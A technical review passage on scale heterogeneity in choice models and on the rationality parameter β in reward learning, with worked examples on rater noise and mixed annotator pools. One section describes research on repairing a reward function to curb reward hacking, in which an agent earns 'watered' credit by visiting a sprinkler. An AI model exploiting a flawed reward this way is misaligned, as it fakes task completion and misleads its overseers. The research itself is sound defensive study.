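The analyst chooses the shape of the distribution, usually normal. The coefficients can be correlated, so that people who care more about one attribute tend to care more, or less, about another. With K attributes there are K(K − 1)/2 correlations, or 45 for ten attributes, and many applied researchers set them all to zero.

The scaled logit expresses Louviere's claim in its purest form. Everyone has the same taste weights, b, and people differ only in λ:

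βₙ = λₙb

Researchers usually assume that λₙ follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive, with an average of 1. A single parameter, τ, sets how much λₙ varies. At τ = 0 the model is an ordinary logit. Since λₙ cancels from every ratio of coefficients, everyone in the model has the same willingness to pay.

The economist Michael Keane proposed combining the two in 2006. In the resulting generalized multinomial logit, person n's coefficients are:

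βₙ = λₙb + γηₙ + (1 − γ)λₙηₙ

Here ηₙ is the person's own departure from the average tastes, and the mixing parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much λₙ scales that departure. Suppose b is 1 for some attribute, and a person has ηₙ = 0.5 and λₙ = 2. The coefficient is 3 if γ = 0, because λₙ doubles both the average and the departure, and 2.5 if γ = 1, because it doubles only the average. As Hess and Rose point out, λₙ is a scale parameter in the usual sense only when γ = 0. The model becomes a mixed logit if λₙ is fixed at 1 for everyone, and a scaled logit if ηₙ is fixed at 0.

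### The comparison on ten datasets

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) compared the three models in a working paper that *Marketing Science* published in 2010 as *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. They used ten surveys: three about medical tests, one about mobile phones, and two each about pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They ranked the models mainly by BIC and CAIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters more heavily than AIC does.

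A model with varying scale ranked first by both measures in all ten surveys. The generalized logit ranked first in seven, and the scaled logit did so in the phone survey and both charge card surveys. In the phone survey, the scaled logit had 17 parameters, compared with 45 for the mixed logit. By AIC, the mixed logit did slightly better in the two charge card surveys.

Fiebig and colleagues also looked at how much varying scale could explain by itself. One of the medical surveys asked Ashkenazi Jews whether they would take a test for Tay–Sachs disease, for cystic fibrosis, for both or for neither. The log-likelihood was −3,717 in an ordinary logit, −3,223 when only λ varied, and about −2,480 in the generalized logit. Varying scale alone therefore achieved 40% of the total improvement. The share differed widely between subjects:

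| Choices | Share of the improvement from varying scale alone |
|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 71% |
| Medical tests | 40% to 66% |
| Pizza, holidays and charge cards | 13% to 23% |

They suggest that people differ more in consistency when the options are hard to understand, as medical risks and phone features can be, but call this hypothesis preliminary. They tried to explain λ by people's characteristics and by the complexity of the questions, with little success.

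The shares can also overstate the role of noise, because a model in which only λ can vary also fits differences in taste as differences in λ. In the Tay–Sachs survey, τ was 1.14 when only λ varied and 0.45 in the generalized logit.

To check whether BIC can detect varying scale, Fiebig and colleagues simulated 80 datasets, half from a mixed logit and half from a generalized logit. BIC was right in 68 and wrongly indicated varying scale in five. However, tastes in the simulated mixed logits were always normally distributed, as the fitted mixed logit assumed, so the simulations can't show which model BIC would favour if λ were constant and tastes had some other distribution.

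### Scale as one source of correlation

Hess and Rose accept that people may differ in consistency, but argue that none of these models can separate such differences from differences in taste. Hess and Train (2017) explain why in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. Because λ multiplies every coefficient, differences in scale between people make the coefficients correlated, but so do many other things.

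Their example is a programme that offers rebates and cheap financing to people who buy efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to financing, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in consistency raise it. Suppose the estimated correlation is 0.3. If both coefficients have a variance of 1, the three contributions might be +0.5, −0.2 and 0, or +0.2, −0.2 and +0.3. The total is 0.3 in both cases, and we can estimate only the total from the data.

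The algebra is simplest when all coefficients are positive and λ is independent of tastes. Each coefficient is the product of λ and a taste weight, so its logarithm is a sum, and for two attributes:

Cov(ln β₁, ln β₂) = Var(ln λ) + Cov(ln b₁, ln b₂)

We can estimate the left-hand side from the choices. A lower covariance between tastes can offset a large variance in λ, and the model will fit just as well.

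### Why a better fit does not settle it

Adding a varying λ also changes the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution multiplied by a lognormal one has longer tails than a normal distribution, and may fit better for that reason alone. Hess and Rose show this with a survey of 2,197 people in Denmark who chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost:

| Distribution of tastes | Separate λₙ? | Log-likelihood | Parameters |
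|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | No | −9,654.0 | 5 |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | −9,347.3 | 6 |
| Lognormal, correlated | No | −9,326.7 | 5 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | Yes | −9,326.5 | 5 |

Adding λₙ to the normal model improves the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, which many researchers would take as strong evidence of varying consistency. But the correlated lognormal model does even better, with one fewer parameter and no separate λₙ.

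The two lognormal models are the same model written in two ways, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. The tiny difference in fit comes from simulation error. In the version with λₙ, the variation in scale is very large and highly significant, while in the other version the same pattern appears as correlated tastes. Collecting more answers of this kind could not show which description is right.

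The scaled logit can also mislead in practice. In the same Danish data, it fitted 1,121 points better than the ordinary logit with only one extra parameter, and it cut the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 kroner to 9. But it still fitted more than 900 points worse than the correlated lognormal model, which lets people differ in how they trade time against money.

Two features of the ten-survey comparison also complicate its result. Five of the surveys had so many attributes that Fiebig and colleagues could not estimate all the correlations, so the comparison for those surveys included no mixed logit with free correlations. They also did not multiply the constants for named options by λₙ, because doing so made the estimates unstable. In a random utility model, noise shrinks the constants along with the other coefficients. Hess and Train conclude that a model with unscaled constants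 does not represent varying scale at all, although it may still describe the data usefully. The scaled logits that performed best in three surveys had unscaled constants, which could vary from person to person independently of λₙ.

### The weak test that remains

A researcher can still test whether varying scale could be the only source of correlation. Hess and Train describe a test that compares a model with all correlations free to a generalized logit with uncorrelated tastes, where λₙ alone produces the correlations. Each coefficient must have the same distribution in both models. Otherwise, the test would partly measure differences in the distributions' shapes, as in the Danish example.

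The restricted model replaces K(K − 1)/2 correlations with one parameter. With two attributes there is only one correlation, so the restriction saves no parameters and cannot be tested. With more attributes, the test can reject the restricted model. In the Tay–Sachs survey, removing the correlations between tastes from the generalized logit lowered the log-likelihood by more than 250 points. The test statistic is therefore above 500, against a threshold of about 73 for 55 correlations, so noise alone does not explain why the coefficients were correlated.

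If the test does not reject, the researcher may say that the correlations are compatible with varying scale as their only source. This does not show that scale varies, because the sample may be too small to reveal other sources, and tastes can happen to produce the same pattern.

### The case for the generalized logit

The defenders' best reply is that the model describes people well, whatever its parameters mean. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, note that it adds only two parameters to the normal mixed logit, takes little extra effort to estimate and often fits much better. It fits better because it can represent two kinds of people whom a normal distribution tends to miss.

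Some people decide almost entirely on one attribute. In one of the pizza surveys, 328 people each made 32 choices between two delivery services. Fiebig and colleagues found that 24 of them always chose the service with fresh ingredients when the two differed on ingredients, and 27 always chose the cheaper one. Other people hardly responded to any attribute. A normal mixed logit can produce an unresponsive person like this only if all of that person's coefficients are near zero. Allowing the coefficients to be correlated helps only if each one's spread is proportional to its average. In the generalized logit, a λₙ near zero is enough.

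The two models make different predictions about individuals. Suppose one pizza service switches to fresh ingredients and charges $4 more. The generalized logit predicted that 8% of people would be almost certain to choose it and 5% almost certain to avoid it, while the mixed logit predicted practically nobody at either extreme. The predicted market shares were almost identical. The predictions about individuals would matter to a company deciding what range of pizzas to sell, but a company that only needs to forecast total sales could use either model.

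This defence holds even if λₙ does not measure consistency. Keane and Wasi acknowledge that some readers may prefer to treat the generalized logit as just another distribution of coefficients. In two of their three case studies, a mixture of several normal distributions, which has no separate scale term, fitted substantially better. Long tails and clusters of unusual people evidently matter in these data, but a model can represent them without assuming that noise differs from person to person.

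Louviere's method fits a separate model to each person, which avoids the argument about distributions. Like the plot for two datasets, it can show whether one person's coefficients are roughly a constant multiple of another's, but not whether a difference in noise is the reason.

The dispute may matter little for some purposes. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, found that a model with only varying scale fitted worse than one with only varying tastes. A model with both fitted best, but leaving out varying scale changed estimates of willingness to pay and predicted responses to price changes much less than leaving out varying tastes did. They caution that more studies are needed before generalising.

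### Scale-adjusted latent classes

A latent class model divides people into a few hidden classes, each with its own coefficients. In 2005 Magidson and Vermunt proposed a scale-adjusted version, which has one set of classes for tastes and another for scale. Someone in taste class c and scale class d has coefficients λ_d b_c, and the model averages over all the combinations:

P(person n's answers) = Σ_c Σ_d π_cd ∏ₜ P(choice in question t | λ_d b_c)

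The share of people in each combination is π_cd, and one scale class has λ fixed at 1. With three taste classes, two scale classes and five attributes, the model has six groups. Their coefficients take 16 parameters (15 taste weights and one relative scale), compared with 30 in an ordinary six-class model.

Davis and colleagues write that the scale-adjusted latent class model effectively separates taste from noise. Hess and Train disagree, because the classes in an ordinary latent class model can already differ in the overall size of their coefficients. The scale-adjusted model only restricts how they differ. It will usually fit better than an ordinary model with three classes, but it has six groups, so the better fit is not evidence about noise. Comparing it with an ordinary model with six classes tests whether the restriction is reasonable. Even if it is, the comparison doesn't explain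 why one group's coefficients are all smaller.

A scale class with λ near zero is easy to misinterpret. Its coefficients are near zero whatever taste weights the model assigns, so the model can give it the same tastes as everyone else and fit almost as well. In Davis and colleagues' survey on ecological damage, 68 of the 318 respondents appeared to have chosen at random. An analyst could conclude that these 68 people shared the others' preferences, even though their answers contained almost no information about preferences. Davis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report every group's scale and to recalculate the coefficients and their significance for each group.

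### Willingness-to-pay space

Some researchers try to deal with scale by estimating willingness to pay directly. The utility in the first bus survey, −0.06 × minutes − 0.30 × fare, can also be written as:

V = −0.30 × (fare + 0.20 × minutes)

The $0.20 that a passenger would pay to save a minute is now a parameter of the model. Choice modellers call this form willingness-to-pay space, and the usual form preference space. Hess's note *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (November 2026) explains when the two are the same model. If coefficients do not vary randomly between people, the two forms give identical fits, willingness to pay and standard errors.

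Researchers often call the cost coefficient in front of the bracket "the scale parameter". Hess considers this misleading, since the coefficient measures sensitivity to cost, which can differ for reasons unrelated to noise. Suppose richer passengers mind a dollar half as much but mind a minute just as much, so they would pay 40 cents instead of 20 to save a minute. To capture this, the analyst has to let income change the weight on the fare inside the bracket. If income changes the number in front instead, its effect cancels out of willingness to pay, and income affects only scale in the model.

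Working in dollars doesn't remove the noise either. Hess and Train show that it converts the noise into dollars by dividing it by the cost coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.30 in absolute size, the noise for each option has a standard deviation of 1.28/0.30, or about $4.30. In the second bus survey, where the coefficient was half as large, the standard deviation was about $8.60. These amounts can be estimated, but the second may be larger either because the passengers chose more erratically or because a dollar mattered less to them.

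The noise still affects forecasts. In the pizza survey, the generalized logit implied that 20% of people would pay $4 extra for gourmet pizza, yet Fiebig and colleagues predicted that about 39% would choose it at that price. Noise can reconcile these figures, which they see as contradictory, because it leads some people to choose a pizza whose listed attributes are not worth the extra money to them.

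When coefficients vary randomly, researchers often assume for convenience that they are independent, and this assumption means opposite things in the two spaces. In preference space, independent coefficients imply that people who mind cost more have a lower willingness to pay. In willingness-to-pay space, independence implies that people who mind cost more also mind time more, which is the pattern that varying scale would produce. If v is the value of a minute, the implied covariance is:

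Cov(β_time, β_cost) = mean(v) × Var(β_cost)

A better fit in one space therefore shows which assumption suits the data, not which space is better or whether scale varies. Hess proves that the difference between the spaces disappears for lognormal coefficients if the analyst estimates all the correlations. It also disappears for latent classes with unrestricted coefficients, provided no class ignores cost.

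### Which model to fit and what to say about scale

Hess and Train recommend that researchers who want to allow for every source of correlation use a mixed logit with all coefficients random and all correlations free. Standard software can estimate this model, and Bayesian methods handle large numbers of parameters well. To estimate an average willingness to pay, researchers should choose a distribution for the cost coefficient that cannot overlap zero, such as a lognormal. The standard generalized logit does not meet this requirement, so its average willingness to pay is undefined.

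A simpler model may be better when each person gives few answers. Keane and Wasi's *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2013) covered ten datasets. According to Hess and Train, the data often supported restrictions on the correlations, but the suitable restrictions varied by dataset, so researchers need to test them on their own data.

| Model | When to use it | What the researcher can say about scale |
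|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit with free correlations | As the default, with enough answers per person | "Differences in consistency may contribute to these correlations." |
| Scaled logit | As a benchmark for richer models | "One common multiplier explains this much of the improvement in fit." |
| Generalized logit | When some people are extreme or nearly random and the model must stay small | "A distribution with longer tails fits these choices better." |
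| Scale-adjusted latent classes | To describe a few segments | "These groups make similar trade-offs, but one responds less to every attribute." |
| Willingness-to-pay space | To estimate the distribution of willingness to pay | "Measured in dollars, unexplained influences are larger for some people." |

None of these models can show that some people choose less consistently than others whose preferences are equally strong. Letting λₙ depend on age or education as well as on chance does not help, because the estimated effect of age also includes any other variation in the coefficients that is related to age. To support such a claim, the researcher needs an assumption about tastes from outside the model or further data, such as answers to repeated questions.

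## Setting the rationality parameter when learning rewards

Choice modellers argue about whether they can estimate differences in λ, while researchers in reward learning usually just choose a value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work mostly either left the parameter out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one constant for every kind of feedback. Fixing the parameter in these ways can be harmless or do serious damage, depending on what else the model assumes.

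### Boltzmann rationality

People can show an AI system what they want in several ways. Besides comparing two results, they can demonstrate a task themselves or stop a robot that is about to do something wrong. The Boltzmann-rational model treats each of these as a choice from a set of options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general form, in which the chance of choosing option c is:

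P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

The sum runs over all the options, and r(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. The set of options depends on the kind of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person chooses between |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Two examples of behaviour |
| Demonstration | At each step, all the available actions |
| Emergency stop | All the moments at which the person could stop the robot |

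For a demonstration, the reward of an action includes what the person can expect to gain afterwards.

This is the logit model again, with β in place of λ. Despite the word "rationality", a low β can come from the interface rather than the person. Someone who steers a robot with a hard-to-control joystick may have a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons.

### When β only sets the unit

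If a developer has only comparisons and the reward model can give scores of any size, fixing β at 1 only sets the unit of the scores, and a wrong value doesn't change the order of the responses. The same is true of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which of two policies (rules for acting) is better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a theorem that a wrong β in the Boltzmann-rational model doesn't change the learned ordering of policies. These results assume the learner knows the exact probability of every choice, so they don't cover errors from having little data.

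The unit can still matter when developers train a language model on the scores, because they often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If all the scores are twice as large, developers have to double the penalty to get the same result.

### When the value matters

A wrong β does harm when the reward can't grow or shrink to compensate. A common cause is a prior, which is a starting belief about how large rewards are likely to be. A penalty on large rewards has the same effect.

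Suppose the prior for the gap between two responses is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The choices depend on the product βΔu, and the prior for that product has a standard deviation of β. With a low β, a few answers hardly change the predictions, and with a high β they change them a great deal. If a rater has preferred the first response three times out of three, the most probable gap gives these predictions for the next answer:

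| Assumed β | Predicted chance that the rater prefers the first response again |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.4% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 98.6% |

With enough answers, the differences between these predictions would disappear.

A limit on the reward can cause errors that more data won't remove. If every score has to lie between 0 and 1, no two scores can differ by more than 1, so a model with β = 1 can't predict a majority above 73%. To fit raters who agree 95% of the time, β has to be at least 2.9.

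The developer also can't choose the unit of utility freely if part of the utility is already known. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people compare outcomes that come with payments, and each unit of money adds one unit of utility. Their choices depend on β times the difference in payment. The planner knows that difference and so has to estimate β if it is unknown. Models in which β varies between raters or contexts also need a restriction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without one, β could not be distinguished from the reward difference.

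Combining several kinds of feedback brings back the problem of relative scale. Comparisons and demonstrations may reflect the same reward, but each has its own β. If a developer assumes the same β for careful comparisons and clumsy demonstrations, the demonstrations will have too much influence on the learned reward.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested how much damage such errors do. Their method learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, with a separate noise model for each. They simulated very noisy feedback but kept the settings for a nearly perfect person. For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the model assumed 5. For demonstrations, the values were 0.1 and 10. These are the average results of ten runs in a small grid world, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is close to the best possible:

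| Feedback used | Score when the assumptions are right | Score when one kind is much noisier than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 59 | 47 |
| Demonstrations only | 80 | 15 |
| All four kinds, with noisy comparisons | 100 | 90 |
| All four kinds, with noisy demonstrations | 100 | 38 |

The combined data included 64 comparisons but only one demonstration. That demonstration was bad, but the model treated it as almost perfect, and this was enough to spoil the result.

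The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assuming the wrong β. At β = 0.01 the comparisons are almost coin flips, so a model with the correct β would also have learned little from them. Baur and colleagues did not test such a model.

### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues argued for measuring β. In their calibration phase, researchers give a person a known reward function and ask for feedback that fits it. Because the researchers then know the differences in reward between the options, they can estimate β by choosing the value that makes the person's answers most probable.

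In their simulations, people moved around a grid whose coloured cells carried different rewards. To calibrate, the researchers collected five answers for each of four known reward functions. They then collected five answers about an unknown reward and inferred it from among a fixed set of 1,000 candidates. They measured regret, which is how much true reward a system loses by acting on the inferred reward.

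The fitted β worked about as well as the true value for comparisons, demonstrations and stops. When the feedback was very noisy, both led to much lower regret than the default β of 1.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For optimists, the fitted β varied widely between reward functions, so a value calibrated on one task was a poor estimate for the next. Modeling the actual bias often worked much better than fitting β.

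*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of what β can't capture. A person in a grid world walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, this choice suggests that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's simulations, the inferred rewards were far less accurate when the model assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 than when it described the person's biases correctly.

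Ghosal and colleagues then tested their method on seven real people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. For each reward function, they fitted β to the feedback on the other four. Using the fitted β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

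Seven people is a very small sample. The method also assumes that people are as consistent about a reward researchers assign them as they are about their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt an assigned reward function, and that researchers need ways to fit β that don't depend on this.

### Choosing what to ask

Some systems choose their own questions by calculating how much each one would reduce their uncertainty. The assumed β affects both which question the system asks and how it interprets the answer.

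Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when people chose consistently. A demonstration can be more informative because the person chooses from many possible actions instead of two. When β was low for every kind of feedback, comparisons were more informative. A person who chooses almost at random from many actions will often pick one that gives little information about the reward. A comparison can leave those actions out and offer two options that distinguish between the rewards still under consideration.

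In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A system that uses the default of 1 for all three gives demonstrations too much weight and asks for too few comparisons. Using the correct values was especially important for choosing questions in this simulation. In another, the default was too high for every kind of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The correct values then mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. In the study with real people, fitting β helped most when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

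### Guessing too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't measure β to guess low. With a high β, a single mistake counts as strong evidence against the true reward. If a person picks an option whose true reward is 1 lower than the best option's, the model under the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 but less than 0.005% at β = 10. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the developer assumes, so a low guess only makes the system less confident.

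Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a newer method. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of consistency, from random to optimal, and trained the system on each demonstrator with each of the four values of β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the system did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

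This is partly because their system starts with a normal prior over the rewards, so a lower β gives the prior more influence and keeps the system from overfitting to a few demonstrations. If β is very low, though, the system learns almost nothing, as in the example with three answers. Guessing low also doesn't help when there is no prior and the rewards can take any size, because the fitted rewards grow to compensate.

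### What a teacher's mistakes reveal

A consistent teacher is not always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that chooses which of several teachers to ask for each comparison. All the teachers share the same reward, and the system knows each teacher's β.

Suppose A is better than B by a gap of Δu = 1. A perfectly consistent teacher always picks A, and would do so even if the gap were 0.1 or 10, so these answers show only the order. A teacher with λ = 1 picks B 27% of the time. Given λ = 1, the system can calculate the gap from how often the teacher picks B, because ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Without λ, it can calculate only the product λΔu.

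Too many mistakes are also unhelpful. According to the logit formula, 1,000 answers about a true gap of 1 would measure it with the following precision:

| Known λ | Share of wrong answers | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.005% | Usually no estimate, because there are no mistakes |

The best λ for measuring a gap of 1 is about 2.4. For a gap of 0.1 it would be about 24, so a teacher who is too consistent for one comparison may be ideal for another where the options are closer in value.

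Barnett and colleagues prove that the system's belief converges to the true reward as the number of random questions grows, provided every teacher's β is known, positive and finite. A teacher with β = 0 provides no information. Perfectly consistent teachers can reveal the ratios between reward weights if they compare enough different pairs, but not the overall size of the weights.

The researchers tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations, where the system had to learn how much people valued cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. It asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. For each question, it chose from 21 teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, the one whose answer would reduce the expected error most. This worked better than always asking the most consistent teacher, choosing teachers at random or always asking one with β = 1. The system tended to start with consistent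 teachers, who quickly show which option is better, and then move to noisier ones to learn how much better it is.

The error measures in this test included the overall size of the weights. Ranking restaurants requires only the ratios between the weights, so noisier teachers may be less useful for ranking than the results suggest. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, each teacher's β may be unknown and teachers may want different things.

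### When labels are noisier than the model assumes

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a human-written reward function and learns a correction to add to it. In the test, an agent has to water all the tomatoes in a grid, but the faulty reward also treats them as watered when the agent goes to a sprinkler. The method did worse when the temperature of the simulated labels doubled.

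The method can't freely rescale the reward, because the faulty original reward already has a fixed size. At double the temperature, the labels fit a reward half as large as the true one. To match them, the correction would have to shrink even the correct parts of the original reward. The method penalises changes to behaviour that the original reward ranked correctly, but this penalty fades during training.

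The result could also occur without any problem of scale, because noisier labels each carry less information. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the test with a model that is given the correct temperature. The test also covered only one simple environment, so it doesn't show how much noise the method could tolerate in others.

### Lowering β for biased answers

A more recent proposal changes β from one comparison to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's answer. They then set β for that comparison:

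β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 but only 0.05 when D is 0.5. In practice, the formula comes close to deleting the answers that the judge considers biased.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and one that reflected the bias, and the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. With β = 1 for every label, a Bradley–Terry model scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for each of the three biased ones, the correct answer scores higher by about 2.5. Using a different constant β for all four labels would change the size of the gap, but the biased answer would still score higher.

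The results fit this calculation. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels and then trained a language model to score well on it. The language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 67.6% after training with varying β, and about 1.7% after training with any of the constant values. On a separate test of truthfulness, the method made no significant difference.

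A second dataset had only 205 questions, 21 of them in the test set. The method again did much better than a constant β, at 49% against 9% to 10%. It also did about 8 percentage points better than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version whose judge considered only whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, without assessing the chosen answer, did no better than a constant β.

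The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the larger dataset, performance improved by more than 80 percentage points for every kind of bias that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time. It improved by 1 point or less for the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to correct the judge when it was systematically wrong. They compared their method with constant and random values of β, but not with discarding the answers that the judge flagged, so the experiments don't show whether adjusting β works better than discarding those answers.

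In this method, β measures how much to trust a label rather than how consistently a person chooses. A rater with a low β picks the better option slightly more than half the time, but these simulated raters picked the worse one 75% of the time, which no positive β predicts. Lowering β reduces the influence of such answers without modelling why raters gave them.

Horter and colleagues recognise that overriding what people say they prefer can be paternalistic. They defend doing so for biases that psychologists have studied for decades, and their test questions had correct answers. Many comparisons of AI responses are about tone, style or values, where there may be no correct answer to check the judge against. If the judge marks an unusual preference as a bias, lowering β will make the reward model reflect the judge's taste more than the annotator's.

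## What mixing rater pools does to learned reward gaps

Developers often train one reward model on comparisons from several pools of raters, such as contractors, volunteers and experts. The standard Bradley–Terry fit gives every pool the same λ, usually 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between annotators, including in how consistent they are, can bias the learned rewards. The kind of bias depends on which pairs each pool labels and on whether the pools want the same things.

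In most examples in this section, careful raters have λ = 2 and noisy raters have λ = 0.5. The number of labels is unlimited, so none of the errors come from too little data.

### Both pools label the same pairs

Suppose the two pools have the same preferences and each supplies half of the labels for every pair. The share of labels that favour the better response is then the average of two logit probabilities:

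p̄ = ½ × 1/(1 + exp(−2Δu)) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(−0.5Δu))

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call this average the pooled win probability. They show that the training loss for a pair is smallest when the model predicts exactly this probability. The fitted gap is therefore its logit:

Fitted gap = ln(p̄/(1 − p̄))

| True gap | Careful raters who pick the better response | Noisy raters who pick it | Pooled share | Fitted gap | Fitted gap ÷ true gap |
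|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 65% | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88% | 94% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 98% | 99% | 4.70 | 0.59 |

The mixture compresses large gaps more than small ones. A true gap of 4 is four times as large as a true gap of 1, but the fitted gap for the first is only 2.5 times the fitted gap for the second. A single pool would multiply every gap by the same number, which only changes the units.

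The slope of the fitted gap against the true gap shows why. With pool k supplying a share wₖ of the labels and choosing the better response with probability pₖ, the slope is:

Slope = Σ wₖλₖpₖ(1 − pₖ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

When the gap is close to zero, every pₖ is close to one half, and the slope is the mean λ, here 1.25. When the gap is large, careful raters almost never pick the worse response, so nearly all the votes for it come from noisy raters (more than 99% at a gap of 4). The fitted gap then depends on how quickly those votes decline as the true gap grows, and the slope falls towards the lowest λ, here 0.5.

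A few very noisy raters can limit the largest reward gaps. If 10% of labels are random clicks (λ = 0), no response can win more than 95% of the votes. The fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, however bad the worse response is.

Compression can change a developer's decisions. Suppose one update to a language model prevents a serious mistake on one prompt, for a true gain of 4, and another makes small improvements on three prompts, for a true gain of 1 on each. The first update is better, by 4 to 3. But under the fitted rewards, the first gains 2.76 and the second gains 3.32 (about 1.11 per prompt), so the developer would choose the second.

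Responses to the same prompt stay in the correct order if raters compare all the pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals a response's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. If every pair gets the same mix of raters, that chance is higher for responses with higher true utility. The Borda count result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

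With fewer comparisons, the learned order can be wrong even though both pools label every pair in the data. Suppose raters compare the best response only with the worst, which is truly 4 points below it. The best response's learned score is then 2.76 above the worst. Another response is truly 3 points above the worst, but raters compare the two only indirectly, through two intermediate responses in steps of 1 point. Its learned score is 3.32 above the worst, so it ranks above the best response.

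An auditor can detect compression where the comparisons form a loop. If three responses have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds are 1.11 for each neighbouring pair and 1.79 for the outer pair. In a Bradley–Terry model, the outer gap must equal the sum of the two neighbouring gaps, which would be 2.21 here. The best-fitting scores are 0.99 apart. They predict majorities of 73% for the neighbouring pairs and 88% for the outer pair, while the true majorities are 75% and 86%.

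One sign of mixed pools is that raters agree more than the model predicts on pairs with small fitted gaps and less on pairs with large ones. Occasional random clicks by otherwise identical raters would produce the same pattern. To check whether the pools differ, the auditor can plot the size of the majority against the fitted gap separately for each pool, or apply the Swait–Louviere test.

### Each pool labels different pairs

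Learned rewards can reverse the true order of two responses when each pool labels its own pairs. Suppose three responses have true utilities of A = 1, C = 0.5 and B = 0. Noisy raters compare A with B, careful raters compare C with B, and nobody compares A with C.

| Comparison | λ | True gap | λΔu | Majority | Score the model gives the winner, with B at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | A = 0.5 |
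| C with B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | C = 1 |

The model ranks C above A, although raters in both pools would usually pick A over C if asked. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because it only measures the two majorities more precisely. The model already predicts both majorities exactly, so an auditor who checks only its fit to the data will find nothing wrong.

Direct comparisons between A and C can correct the ranking. If an even mix of the two pools compares A with C as often as the pools compare the other pairs, the scores become about 0.87 for A and 0.61 for C. The ranking is right, but the fitted scores still understate A's lead, because A should be twice as far above B as C is.

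When rater pools are mixed, the learned reward gaps depend on how often raters see each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of scores fits the majority preference on every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit finds the closest overall match and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. A developer who sends more comparisons to one pool therefore changes the learned rewards, even if nobody's preferences change.

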